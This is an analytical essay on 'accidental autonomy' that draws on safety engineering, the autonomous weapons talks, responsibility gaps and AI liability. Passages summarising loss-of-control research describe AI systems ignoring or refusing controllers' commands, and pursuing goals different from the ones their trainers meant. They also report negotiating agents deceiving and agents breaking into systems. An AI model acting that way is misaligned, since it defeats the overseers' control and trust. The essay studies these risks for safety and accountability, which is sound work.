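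The functional test covers machines that act alone but misses cases where human approval is only a formality. The Patriot crew approved the launch against the Tornado, so the battery didn't engage a target without human intervention on that occasion, even though the computer had largely determined the decision. The AI Act's definition handles such cases better because it includes systems that only make recommendations.

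### The weapons talks in November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but have not agreed on a binding rule about human control. According to Wood, the group of experts now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful human control", probably because some states found the earlier phrase too political.

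The argument about substance continued after the wording changed. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report vol 14 no 1*, which covers talks in early 2026, records that one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that doesn't allow for human control, whichever term is used for it. Some participants also complained that the latest draft no longer included agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability. Losing traceability would matter a good deal to anyone who accepts Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account.

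The UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had called for a binding agreement by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. WILPF's *Celebrating Feminists' Voices, Inspiring Global Peace* reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement by the middle of the convention's review conference in November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged the conference to allow one year for negotiating a treaty.

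The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to start formal negotiations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked them and that the convention's 128 member countries will keep talking until 2028. *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua that relays reports by the Guardian and the Associated Press, adds that the United States didn't support binding rules either. The convention works by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block negotiations. The countries have not promised that any agreement they reach will be binding.

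A lack of meaningful human control may therefore be the same loss as accidental autonomy, but no treaty obliges anyone to prevent it. Even if such a treaty existed, it would apply to weapons, not to ambulances or housing benefit.

### Whether it matters how people lost control

Imagine three ambulance services that use the same flawed program. The director of one service knows what happens to short calls, but orders her dispatchers to follow the ranking because it saves money. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would presumably say she has meaningful control, since the program does what she wants and she knows she will have to answer for it. They say this of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. They consider control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable.

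The director of another service signs the same order without finding out how the program works. Nobody there both understands the program and expects to answer for it, so the service lacks meaningful human control over it. The program's autonomy is still delegated, because the director signed the order.

At the remaining service, nobody gave an order, and the dispatchers came to rely on the ranking as they got busier. This service lacks meaningful human control for the same reason as the one with the careless director. The autonomy is accidental only here, but the concept of meaningful human control doesn't distinguish between the two services because it can show that control is missing but not how people lost it.

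The difference affects what an inspector would find and what the service should do next. The careless director can produce her order, and needs either to study the program or to withdraw the order. The staff of the service that drifted will sincerely say that dispatchers decide, so they first have to discover that there is a decision to make.

A supporter of meaningful human control can reasonably reply that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend tracing to help prevent accidents as well as to find someone to blame afterward. They want people at every stage who are able and motivated to prevent an accident. An inspector could ask each service who understands the program and expects to answer for it. The service that drifted couldn't name anyone, so she would find the problem even if she had never heard of accidental autonomy. To tell drift from carelessness, she would then only need to ask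 whether anybody had decided on the arrangement.

This reply reduces accidental autonomy to a description of how tracing sometimes fails. The idea might still help a service decide when to check for that failure. A service that knows it can lose control gradually might repeat the inspection whenever demand rises or experienced staff leave, rather than assume that passing it once, when it bought the program, was enough.

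### Whether meaningful human control is too vague

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, meaningful human control could become "an empty platitude". Roff and Moyes more or less concede the point, because they treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that people still need to agree on a definition. The term has since spread well beyond weapons, and in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) was still trying to clear up an ambiguity in the existing accounts.

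If an anti-missile system fires by itself within limits set by a competent commander, Wood would say that the commander controls it, while Article 36's original demand for control over individual attacks would not allow it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that their own conditions leave a lot open. People still have to decide whose reasons a system should respond to, which reasons are relevant and how reliably it must respond, and the answers will differ between a weapon and a car.

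But these accounts mostly disagree about how much control is enough, and they agree about some of the worst cases. The Lion Air pilots didn't have the accurate information that Roff and Moyes require, or the training that Horowitz and Scharre require. MCAS didn't respond to the captain's reasons, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would want it to. The pilots also had no control over MCAS by Wood's standard, because they couldn't extend their will through a device they had never heard of. Courts have long worked with terms no more precise than "meaningful human control", such as "reasonable care", by defining them case by case.

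The complaint also does little to show that accidental autonomy is the better concept. The definition of accidental autonomy requires that no human *effectively* controls the decision, so the concept needs an account of control just as much. It adds the question of what exactly nobody decided, which can be at least as hard to answer.

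## The objection that safety engineering already covers it

Safety engineers already know that machines can work exactly as intended and still kill people. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a case in Afghanistan in which an American soldier used a satellite navigation receiver to set the coordinates for an air strike. The low-battery light came on, so he changed the battery and then pressed "Fire". The receiver's designers had made it reset the coordinates to its own position after a battery change, so he had called in the strike on himself. Three soldiers reportedly died.

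This fits the working definition of accidental autonomy fairly well, because the receiver in effect chose the target and presumably nobody had meant it to. The National Research Council did not use that term. It blamed a failure to consider the larger system when designing the software, and said that *hazard analysis*, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, should have revealed the danger.

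### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, the engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whose theory resembles Faulkner and Nicholson's, treats such cases as central. Her April 2026 article *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* explains that most tools for analysing safety are 50 to 70 years old and assume that accidents begin when a part breaks or a person makes a mistake. But software doesn't wear out. It causes harm when "it does exactly what the developers intended" and this turns out to be unsafe. She traces most of these losses to the software's requirements, which may rest on a wrong assumption or overlook a situation that later arises.

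Leveson's theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of keeping a system within certain limits, such as a maximum pressure in a chemical reactor. An accident happens when the system's controls don't enforce those limits well enough. The cause could be a burst valve, a badly chosen software requirement or a manager who postponed maintenance. Leveson therefore judges risk by how strong the controls are, not by how likely the parts are to fail. Under her theory, the cold bedroom and the crashes that MCAS caused are both ordinary accidents.

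If every accident is a case of inadequate control, STAMP covers accidental autonomy only as a broad category, the way "illness" covers measles, and the objection is a little too easy to make. It would be stronger if the theory helped engineers find these dangers before anyone got hurt, and Leveson says it does.

### Two controllers and one aircraft

STAMP describes control as a loop. A *controller*, which can be a person or a program, acts to keep some process within its limits. It relies on a *process model*, a picture of the process's current state, which is a mental model in a person but may be only a few stored numbers in a program. The controller uses this model to choose a *control action*, and *feedback* from the process then updates the model. The navigation receiver's process model was a set of coordinates, which no longer matched the soldier's mental model after the battery change.

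Complications can arise when a person and a machine act on the same process at once. The National Research Council describes a Boeing 777 that left Perth for Kuala Lumpur in August 2005 with a failed accelerometer. The unit that used the accelerometer's readings had recorded the failure, but a software flaw kept it from rechecking the accelerometer after the power went off and on. The pilot's instruments showed that the aircraft was both flying too fast and in danger of stalling. He disconnected the autopilot and tried to descend, but the auto-throttle, which sets engine power, made the aircraft climb 2,000 feet. He eventually returned to Perth and landed safely.

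In Leveson's terms, the aircraft had two controllers with different process models. The auto-throttle was presumably acting on a false speed, while the pilot could see that his instruments contradicted each other and had decided to descend. Disconnecting the autopilot didn't give him full control, because the auto-throttle could still change the engine power. A new accelerometer and a software patch would have prevented this incident, but another false reading could have caused the same conflict between the pilot and the auto-throttle.

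Faulkner and Nicholson were probably describing something similar when they wrote that accidental autonomy emerges from "differences in models" that compete for control. Leveson's version is clearer because in hers the controllers compete, and an engineer can ask how each one represents the situation, what feedback it gets and which of them prevails. Their idea that small changes add up to a danger also resembles a point of hers. Leveson writes that accidents usually follow a change, and that most happen because an assumption behind the original design has stopped being true. Faulkner and Nicholson's abstract doesn't mention Leveson, so the resemblance doesn't show that they got the idea from her.

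### Four kinds of unsafe action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, is its guide for practitioners.

Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and identify which states of the system could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the controllers, what each one controls, and the actions and feedback that pass between them. For each control action, they work out how it could be unsafe and then what might cause that.

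John Thomas's teaching slides, *STPA Introduction* (2020), list four ways a control action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to act when safety requires it, as when the navigation receiver sends no coordinates while troops are under fire. It may act when acting is dangerous, for instance by sending its own position as the target. It may act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, for example by sending the coordinates before the soldier has re-entered them. It may also stop too soon or go on for too long, which applies better to moving an aircraft's tail than to pressing a button.

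Analysts turn each unsafe action into a rule for a particular controller. One rule might be that the receiver must not transmit a target within a certain distance of its own position. The National Research Council suggests much the same check. Analysts can write this rule without thinking of the receiver as autonomous, but they do have to ask what it could transmit and when.

A later version of the slides, John Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024), has an example in which a spacecraft's computer turns off a thruster in mid-air because its process model wrongly shows that the craft has landed. Thomas emphasises that the software "worked as designed". The case for accidental autonomy includes a criticism of engineers who look only for faults, which therefore doesn't apply to STPA. It is less certain how much better STPA works than older methods. Leveson says that scientific comparisons are only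 beginning, and she is not a neutral judge.

### Whether someone has to foresee the accident

Leveson also thinks engineers can do more about complex systems than Perrow allowed. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely, but deny that accidents are therefore inevitable. They say Perrow reached his conclusion because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning added backups and safety devices. He was right that these can make matters worse. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

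Engineers can make a system safer by removing a hazard, simplifying the design or putting more slack between its parts. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. Supporters of high reliability theory credit good organisation for the safety of air traffic control, but Dulac and colleagues reply that it is safe because its designers deliberately kept it loosely coupled. They add that landings on aircraft carriers, the supporters' other favourite example, have a fairly high accident rate.

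Dulac and colleagues also point out that the designer of a ship can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that could sink it. This partly answers the worry that people can't list decisions they haven't thought of, because an engineer who starts from the loss doesn't need a complete list. An alarm that goes off when a bedroom falls below 14°C would protect the elderly tenant even if nobody had noticed that the entrance hall gets the sun. Still, somebody has to realise that a cold bedroom is a loss the heating system could cause.

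### Automation surprise and mode confusion

An *automation surprise* occurs when a machine does something its operator didn't expect. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings used the phrase as the title of a 1997 handbook chapter. A common cause is *mode confusion*, in which the operator is mistaken about which mode the machine is in or what that mode does. The National Research Council reports that investigators have attributed several aircraft accidents to mode confusion, and that the software in these cases worked as designed but not as the pilots expected.

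*Accidental Systems*, John Rushby's slides for a June 2007 talk on medical devices, uses the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner as an example. The pilot can tell it to climb in several ways, such as at a fixed number of feet per minute or at a fixed airspeed, and can also arm "altitude capture", which makes the aircraft level off at a chosen height. A pilot might naturally assume that this setting stays on however the aircraft climbs.

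Suppose the pilot has set the autopilot to level off at 10,000 feet. Just below that height, the autopilot switches to a mode that ends the climb smoothly. If the pilot then selects a different rate of climb, this cancels both that mode and altitude capture. The aircraft flies through 10,000 feet and keeps climbing until the pilot stops it.

Engineers can look for such surprises in advance. Rushby writes down the pilot's likely mental model as a set of states and the events that lead from one to another, does the same for the real autopilot, and has a program compare the two over every possible sequence of events. Where they differ, a pilot will probably be surprised. This is a better tool for prediction than anything McDermid or Faulkner and Nicholson offered for accidental autonomy, but it works only if someone can guess what the operator believes.

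Mode confusion and accidental autonomy overlap in the case of the Patriot operator who was mistaken about the battery's mode, but each can occur without the other. The MD-88's designers presumably knew when altitude capture would switch off, so they could have described the machine's behaviour correctly if asked the day before an accident. The autopilot's authority was delegated, even if a pilot misunderstood it. The benefits officer who approves 90 claims a day, by contrast, may never be surprised, because nothing the program does contradicts what she expects.

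### Accidental systems

Martyn Thomas, a British safety consultant who is not the John Thomas who teaches STPA, used the phrase "accidental systems", which is much closer to "accidental autonomy". It appears in the title of his 2012 symposium paper, *Accidental Systems, Hidden Assumptions and Safety Assurance*. According to Tech Design Forum's report on his keynote at the symposium, *Near misses don't teach the right lessons* (2012), he meant systems that are designed independently but linked so closely that the combination fails if it loses one key part. Thomas said he had picked up the phrase from Rushby at a study group of the US National Academy of Sciences. This was probably the group that included Perrow and produced the National Research Council report.

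Rushby's slides define accidental systems as ones that people create "without conscious design" by connecting things they designed separately. In his example, a hospital connects a blood pressure sensor to a sensor that measures the height of the patient's bed, to correct the readings when the bed moves. The alarm for dangerously low blood pressure now depends on the bed sensor, which has become as important as the alarm, although the bed sensor's manufacturer may have thought it was only making part of a bed.

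Martyn Thomas was more concerned about satellite navigation. In *Global Navigation Satellite Systems*, Thomas explains that ambulance services use the signals to find patients, ships to enter harbour, and financial firms to timestamp trades. A false signal in a city could cause road accidents and disrupt ambulance dispatch at the same time. Jamming devices cost as little as $20, and "no one has oversight" of all the services that depend on the signals.

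Faulkner and Nicholson presented their paper at the same annual symposium eight years after Thomas's keynote, so they may well have known his phrase. But they don't mention it in their abstract, and there is no direct evidence that they borrowed it.

Accidental systems also differ from accidental autonomy. When a satellite signal fails, many services stop working, but no machine has taken over a decision. The Flash Crash is arguably a better example of an accidental system than of accidental autonomy, because that description doesn't require saying which machine decided the prices.

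### System safety applied to AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI. On this account, a controller needs a way to observe the process, a way to act on it, a model of how it works and a goal that includes safety limits. A person who uses AI for control also needs a model of how the AI behaves.

These conditions help explain what is wrong in the benefits office. The officer has a goal and can act on it, but she can't observe much about each claim and may have only a vague idea of when the program goes wrong. Safety engineers can therefore describe nominal control and identify what is missing without deciding whether the program is autonomous.

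Dobbe also discusses a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on "Autopilot" failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. Investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing its path, and that the car's design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe thinks Tesla should have either made the system able to detect such lorries or limited its use to places where missing one wouldn't matter. An STPA analyst would write down both remedies as limits on a controller.

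*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to connect Leveson's theory with the loss of control over AI. It starts with a simple loop in which a human controller sends commands through an actuator to a process that contains an AI, and a sensor sends feedback to the controller. For each part of the loop, the paper examines how the AI's characteristics could lead to a loss of control.

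Some of the causes they identify lie with the human controller. Regulators may not have set adequate safety limits, or the person may be too slow to keep up. Someone may recognise that the AI should be shut down but be unwilling to do so because the organisation depends on it. Other causes lie in the person's process model. For example, developers may think they have trained an AI to pursue one goal when their training rewarded a slightly different one, and their tests may not reveal the difference.

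The AI may also ignore commands that conflict with its goals. It may refuse a command because it understands the situation better than the controller does and obeying would be dangerous. Finally, commands and reports may arrive late, get lost or be wrong.

Barrett and colleagues collect these scenarios in a table that analysts can use as prompts. They tried it on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to search chat messages for bomb threats, and found that many of the rows applied. This shows that the table is usable, but it is weak evidence that the table would help analysts find dangers that other people miss, because Barrett and colleagues invented both the table and the case.

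Barrett and colleagues also draw on Leveson's observation that control can deteriorate long before an accident. Organisations become complacent when nothing goes wrong, and people's mental models become outdated as the process changes. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a safety review whenever the system changes. This is a problem for those who treat accidental autonomy as a distinct risk. Their best argument was probably that it exists before any accident, but safety engineers already look for dangers of that kind.

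The researchers acknowledge important limits to the framework. They haven't fully dealt with groups of AI agents, AI that modifies itself, systems with no single controller, or control shared between a person and an AI. They consider only systems in operation, not those still in development, and say that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee finding every danger. It is an open question whether the framework would work for AI much more capable than people.

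They also exclude systems in which an AI is the controller, although they note elsewhere that an AI can be both a controller and part of the process under control. Their diagram always shows a human as the controller. Accidental autonomy occurs when such a diagram is wrong, so the framework is least complete for the cases in which a defender of the concept would most want to use it.

### A controller missing from the diagram

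Defenders of the term can make a similar point about STPA. Analysts have to decide which things in the diagram are controllers. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving" as an example of an unsafe control action for a car, and the format requires a named controller at the start. According to a glossary from the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, STPA deals mainly with controllers and the things they control, though it can be useful to consider other parts too. If accidental autonomy means that nobody has noticed that a machine is a controller, the analysts may not notice either, and then they won't list its unsafe control actions.

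This reply is weaker than it looks, because analysts can find the danger without correctly identifying who is in control. Suppose the analysts at the benefits office draw a diagram with the officer as the only controller and the program as a source of feedback. They would still write "Officer stops a benefit when the claimant is entitled to it". They would then ask how this could happen, and two obvious answers are that the program's flag is wrong and that the officer has no time to check it.

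A machine that doesn't appear in the diagram at all is harder to find. The ambulance service that bought a program for planning shifts had no reason to include it in an analysis of dispatching, because the program became part of dispatching only when busy dispatchers began using it to choose the next call. By then, an analysis that was complete when the service bought the program would be out of date, and nobody would have approved a change that might have prompted a new analysis.

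Leveson says engineers need better ways to detect unplanned changes. She proposes that they write down the assumptions on which a system's safety depends and watch for signs that these no longer hold. The ambulance service, for example, might have recorded the assumption that dispatchers choose calls only by the patient's condition. Occasionally checking the dispatchers' screens would have shown that this was no longer true. People may still overlook the assumption that matters, but any method has this difficulty, including one in which engineers look for accidental autonomy.

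Accidental autonomy therefore looks more like a known gap in hazard analysis than a new kind of risk. Analysts can miss a controller, or a machine can become one after they have finished, and Leveson's approach covers both cases. The phrase could still usefully prompt analysts to check the diagram again, as a row in Barrett and colleagues' table could.

A bigger problem is that many of the organisations at risk have never drawn such a diagram. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, with the help of a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell deeply into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe believes that officials would have recognised the danger if their model of the process had included what a false accusation does to a family. Dutch public administration was advanced in its use of computers but had little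 experience of looking for hazards in this way.

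## The objection that the term hides human decisions

If the Dutch authorities had said that their risk system became autonomous by accident, the families they wrongly accused would have had good reason to be angry. Officials chose to use that system and decided how to treat the people it classified as risky. On this view, the term "accidental autonomy" is worse than redundant, because it makes a series of human decisions sound like events that nobody chose.

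The objection mixes three points about what autonomy means, who gets the blame and who benefits from the excuse. The writers who make these points are criticising talk of autonomy in general, not the rare phrase "accidental autonomy", so it isn't obvious how far each point applies to it.

### Whether autonomy can be an accident

The philosopher Linda Eggert writes about "autonomised" harm, in which an algorithm decides whether to harm someone and whom. She uses the word partly to convey that such systems become independent of human agency "as a result of a prior human decision". If autonomy always results from such a decision, accidental autonomy looks like a contradiction.

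But a decision can have results that nobody chose. A homeowner who leaves a key under the doormat makes it easy for a burglar to get in, yet it would be odd to say that she decided to let him in. People at Boeing made choices about MCAS, but those choices don't show that anyone meant it to keep overriding a captain.

Eggert may mean something stricter, since she says that people make these systems *to be* autonomous. That fits her examples, weapons and self-driving cars, because their makers know what they are handing over. She also notes that a system can do some things autonomously while people control the rest. Its makers could therefore grant it one kind of independence and fail to notice another.

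In *Bounded Autonomy*, the closing chapter of a book on military AI, Schraagen doubts that any machine is fully autonomous. He borrows from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people can't know or work out enough to be perfectly rational, so they reason about a simplified picture of the world. Schraagen thinks machines have only "bounded autonomy" in much the same way. A fully autonomous system would keep itself going in any surroundings, work without help and set its own goals, but real systems do these things only within narrow limits.

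His examples include Phalanx and Goalkeeper, automatic weapons from the 1970s that defend ships against incoming threats. Once a sailor activates one, it finds, tracks and fires at targets by itself, but only if their speed and angle of approach are within limits its operators have set. Schraagen calls this "platform autonomy", and contrasts it with the "mission autonomy" of the people who decide beforehand what a weapon should do. Hundreds of people may work on those decisions for months. He compares looking only at what happens after activation to blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by how the hospital organises its work.

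MCAS does look different when the decisions made before the Lion Air crash are considered, because people had chosen the limits within which it acted. Any account of the crash that leaves out those choices is a bad one.

Still, people can set limits without knowing what the limits allow. Schraagen treats programming a weapon's targets as a form of human control, which is reasonable if an army has spent months thinking about those targets. The council also limited its benefits program, which could flag claims but not stop payments. Nobody there noticed that this limit stopped mattering once the officer had only five minutes for each claim.

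### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes the reverse. After some accidents, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation. She says this can happen intentionally or not.

One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where the operators mistakenly shut off the remaining emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began and had kept the reactor running.

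Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story about the official findings mentioned the poor design of the control room only at the end. Even the presidential commission, which found problems throughout the system, wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

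Something similar happened after the Uber crash in Arizona. Press attention soon moved from the driverless car to the safety driver. The authorities cleared Uber of criminal wrongdoing, while the driver faced a possible manslaughter charge.

The phrase "accidental autonomy" has an advantage over "human error" in that it tends to help the operator. If no human effectively controlled MCAS, then the Lion Air captain didn't, and it would be unfair to treat him as the cause of the crash. McDermid's principle that "ought implies can" is also a reason not to blame the pilots.

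The danger is that the phrase also clears everyone else of blame. In the benefits office, the officer's name is on every decision, so she would be the obvious person to blame in a scandal. Saying the program became autonomous by accident would protect her, but it would also protect the head of department who gave her 90 claims a day, unless somebody asked why she had so little time.

### Autonomy as an excuse

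Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, think that the word "autonomous" is part of the problem. Like Porter, they distinguish a machine's independence from the moral autonomy of someone who can answer for what they do, which no current AI system has. But when a company blames a failure on "autonomous behaviour", it sounds as though the company has identified what was responsible, and people stop asking questions.

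Medsker and Virmani point out that an AI agent can delete a company's live database only because people designed its training, authorised its use and gave it permission to delete things. They add that companies often market systems as autonomous when the systems rely on a hidden workforce of data labellers, moderators and junior operators who correct the mistakes.

They use "accountability vacuum" to describe what happens when AI systems can do important things but institutions can't work out who is responsible or remedy the harm quickly enough. They say this happens because nobody controls the whole chain of events, the systems act too fast for people to intervene, and lawmakers wrote the rules for human decisions made one after another.

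Two of their claims are in tension. They say that a machine's apparent decision always results from objectives and constraints that people chose, but also that its actions emerge from many interacting parts "in ways that no individual actor fully controls". A defender of accidental autonomy could accept both, because human choices can shape everything a machine does even if nobody chose the result.

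Organisations do try to blame their automated systems. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the US firm Jones Walker, describe a case in which Air Canada argued that the chatbot on its website was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this. A California law signed in October 2025 goes further by barring anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from defending a civil claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

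The word "accidental" probably makes blaming the machine a more attractive excuse, since people usually call something an accident when they hope to be forgiven. A company that would be embarrassed to blame its machine outright might readily say that the machine had become autonomous by accident.

So far, McDermid, Faulkner and Nicholson have all used the phrase to criticise the people who design and approve systems, not to excuse them. But they are safety engineers, and a defendant's lawyers might use it as an excuse.

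### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the excuse is occasionally true. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what learning machines do. His premise is that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

This works well for ordinary objects. If someone burns down their house with a normal candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias explains the difference by saying that an operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user, because it tells the user what the device will do. (Nobody needs a printed manual for a candle, but everyone knows what it would say.)

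A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and somebody loses a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. It learns by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works, not a sign of bad engineering.

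Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, quotes him as saying that the possibility that a weapon might make unpredicted choices is "inherent in the claim that it is autonomous". Sparrow argues that none of the possible candidates he considers (the programmers, the commanding officer and the weapon itself) can justly be blamed, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

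MCAS doesn't fall into this gap, because it never learned anything. An engineer with the specification could have worked out what it would do with a false reading. If a manual transfers control to the user, as Matthias's remark suggests, then Boeing never transferred control of MCAS to the Lion Air pilots, because it left MCAS out of the manual. By this reasoning, Boeing remained responsible. The Ethiopian pilots had received written instructions, so Boeing had at least partly transferred control to them.

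The gap may be narrower than Matthias thinks even for machines that do learn. He concedes in a note that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. Johnson argues more generally that accepting machines nobody can predict or control doesn't commit a society to accepting that nobody is responsible for them. Engineers are already held responsible for their products, partly because their profession has told the public to expect it, and the law sometimes holds people liable for things they couldn't control. Johnson admits that a gap could open one day, but says it would be "the result of human choices".

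Eggert is less confident, because she thinks some of these replies underestimate how independently a machine can act. But she separates blame from compensation. A person can owe compensation because they caused a harm or benefited from it, even if they did nothing wrong, so victims needn't go uncompensated when no one is to blame.

### Failing to notice

Accidental autonomy might seem to make the responsibility gap much wider. Matthias's argument requires a machine that learns, but a ten-line program can be autonomous by accident. If nobody were responsible for a decision that nobody had delegated, there would be many more harms for which nobody was responsible.

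But people can be responsible for an outcome that nobody decided on. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann discuss the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted lights that might have warned the captain. Presumably nobody decided that the ship should sail with its doors open, but several people were responsible, although it is hard to say how much responsibility each of them had.

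Lauwaert and Oimann call this the problem of many hands. There are people who are responsible, and the difficulty is knowing each one's share. This differs from a true responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible.

They also describe *role responsibility*, meaning the duties that come with a job. A scientist who runs a laboratory has to make sure that the room is properly sealed, even if the subject never crosses her mind. In the same way, the medical director of an ambulance service ought to know how the service chooses which patients to help first. If a program has taken over that choice, she can't excuse herself by saying that she never decided it should, because it was her job to decide. (The tracing condition for meaningful human control asks for someone who accepts this in advance.)

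Her failure to notice may be negligent, depending on what a reasonable person in her position would have foreseen. If dispatchers had told her that breathless callers kept ending up at the bottom of the list, she should have looked into it. The manager can be negligent even if the supplier of the shift-planning program was only unlucky. The supplier could hardly have expected dispatchers to choose calls with it, but a manager who walked past their screens every day might well have noticed.

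Blame also increases with knowledge. In *The Phantom Agent*, a paper from Stanford's centre for legal informatics, Gervais and Nay (2026) describe how American criminal law grades blame. People are negligent if they should have known about a serious risk, and reckless if they did know and carried on. Courts can treat *wilful blindness*, which means deliberately avoiding the facts, as knowledge.

These categories are useful even where no one would consider prosecuting. A head of benefits who never wondered whether five minutes was long enough to check a claim may have been negligent. If her officers had told her it wasn't, she was reckless. If she refused to test them with seeded errors because she was afraid of the result, not knowing the result is a weak excuse.

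On this view, the term "accidental autonomy" narrows the gap in responsibility more than it widens it, because it names a particular oversight for which people can be at fault. This holds only if whoever uses the term also asks who should have noticed.

In some cases, nobody could reasonably have noticed. The Flash Crash may come close to a real gap, because it is hard to name anyone who should have foreseen, before May 2010, exactly how one firm's selling program and the high-frequency traders would affect each other. After the official report came out, however, traders and regulators could no longer say that such a crash was unimaginable.

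### Liability without a theory of autonomy

Courts can handle most of these cases without deciding whether a machine was autonomous. In a negligence claim, the victim broadly has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by breaching it. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that lawsuits over break-ins by AI agents would most likely rest on negligence, whether or not "rogue" fairly describes the agents. The companies that the agents broke into could sue, and their customers and shareholders might too.

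Product liability focuses more on the product than on anyone's carelessness, and in its strict form the victim only has to prove that a defective product caused the harm. American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so product liability mostly didn't apply to it. Gervais and Nay find that courts are increasingly willing to treat AI systems as products, and to ask whether the design was defective, the warnings adequate and the misuse foreseeable.

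In 2025 a federal court in Florida let several claims of this kind proceed against the makers of a chatbot, in a case about the death of a 14-year-old who had used it. Lee and colleagues note that the court has not ruled on whether the claims are true. The same questions apply easily to MCAS, because leaving it out of the manual looks like a failure to warn, whether or not it was autonomous.

Gervais and Nay's own proposal is for harder cases, in which an AI system behaves as if it intended something that no person intended. They call such a system a "phantom agent", because it acts but the law doesn't recognise it as someone who can be responsible. They distinguish a system's legal *status* from the *attribution* of its behaviour to people, and both from *governance*, which covers practical arrangements such as regulation and insurance. They don't want to make the system a legal person.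 They think a firm should answer for its AI agents as an employer has to answer for what employees do in the course of their work, including things the employer never wanted. They also think that the more discretion a firm gives its agents, the more risk it takes on.

They suggest five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Here is a rough attempt to apply them to MCAS and the benefits program.

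| Factor | MCAS | The benefits program |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy and initiative:** does it choose its own means or strategies? | No, it followed a fixed rule, although it started without a pilot's command | No, it only flags claims |
| **Goal persistence:** does it adapt and keep going when something gets in the way? | It kept going, but never changed its method | No |
| **Inducement of reliance:** did its makers design it to win trust? | No, the Lion Air pilots didn't know that it existed | Possibly, through its confident summaries |
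| **Opacity:** is its behaviour hard to explain or reconstruct? | No | Perhaps, if it learned from data |
| **Deployment context:** is the setting dangerous, or are the people affected vulnerable? | Yes | Yes |

Neither system looks much like an agent, so the proposal would add little in the cases that best illustrate accidental autonomy. The proposal suits AI agents better. Gervais and Nay ran 50 trials in which repeated failures obstructed an agent's task. Some agents gave up, but none drifted to a different goal. In a separate experiment, negotiating agents used deception to get their way. Gervais and Nay argue that as such evidence accumulates, firms will find it harder to say that their agents' behaviour surprised them. This argument about foreseeability also applies to accidental autonomy.

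Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, even has a doctrine for authority that nobody meant to give, called *apparent authority*. Suppose a firm's purchasing program orders a lorry that no one at the firm wanted. The firm may have to pay if it had led the seller to reasonably believe that the program could place such orders. The doctrine would not help the tenant in the cold bedroom, because she never relied on anything the landlord had said about the boiler controller, but she could still sue for negligence.

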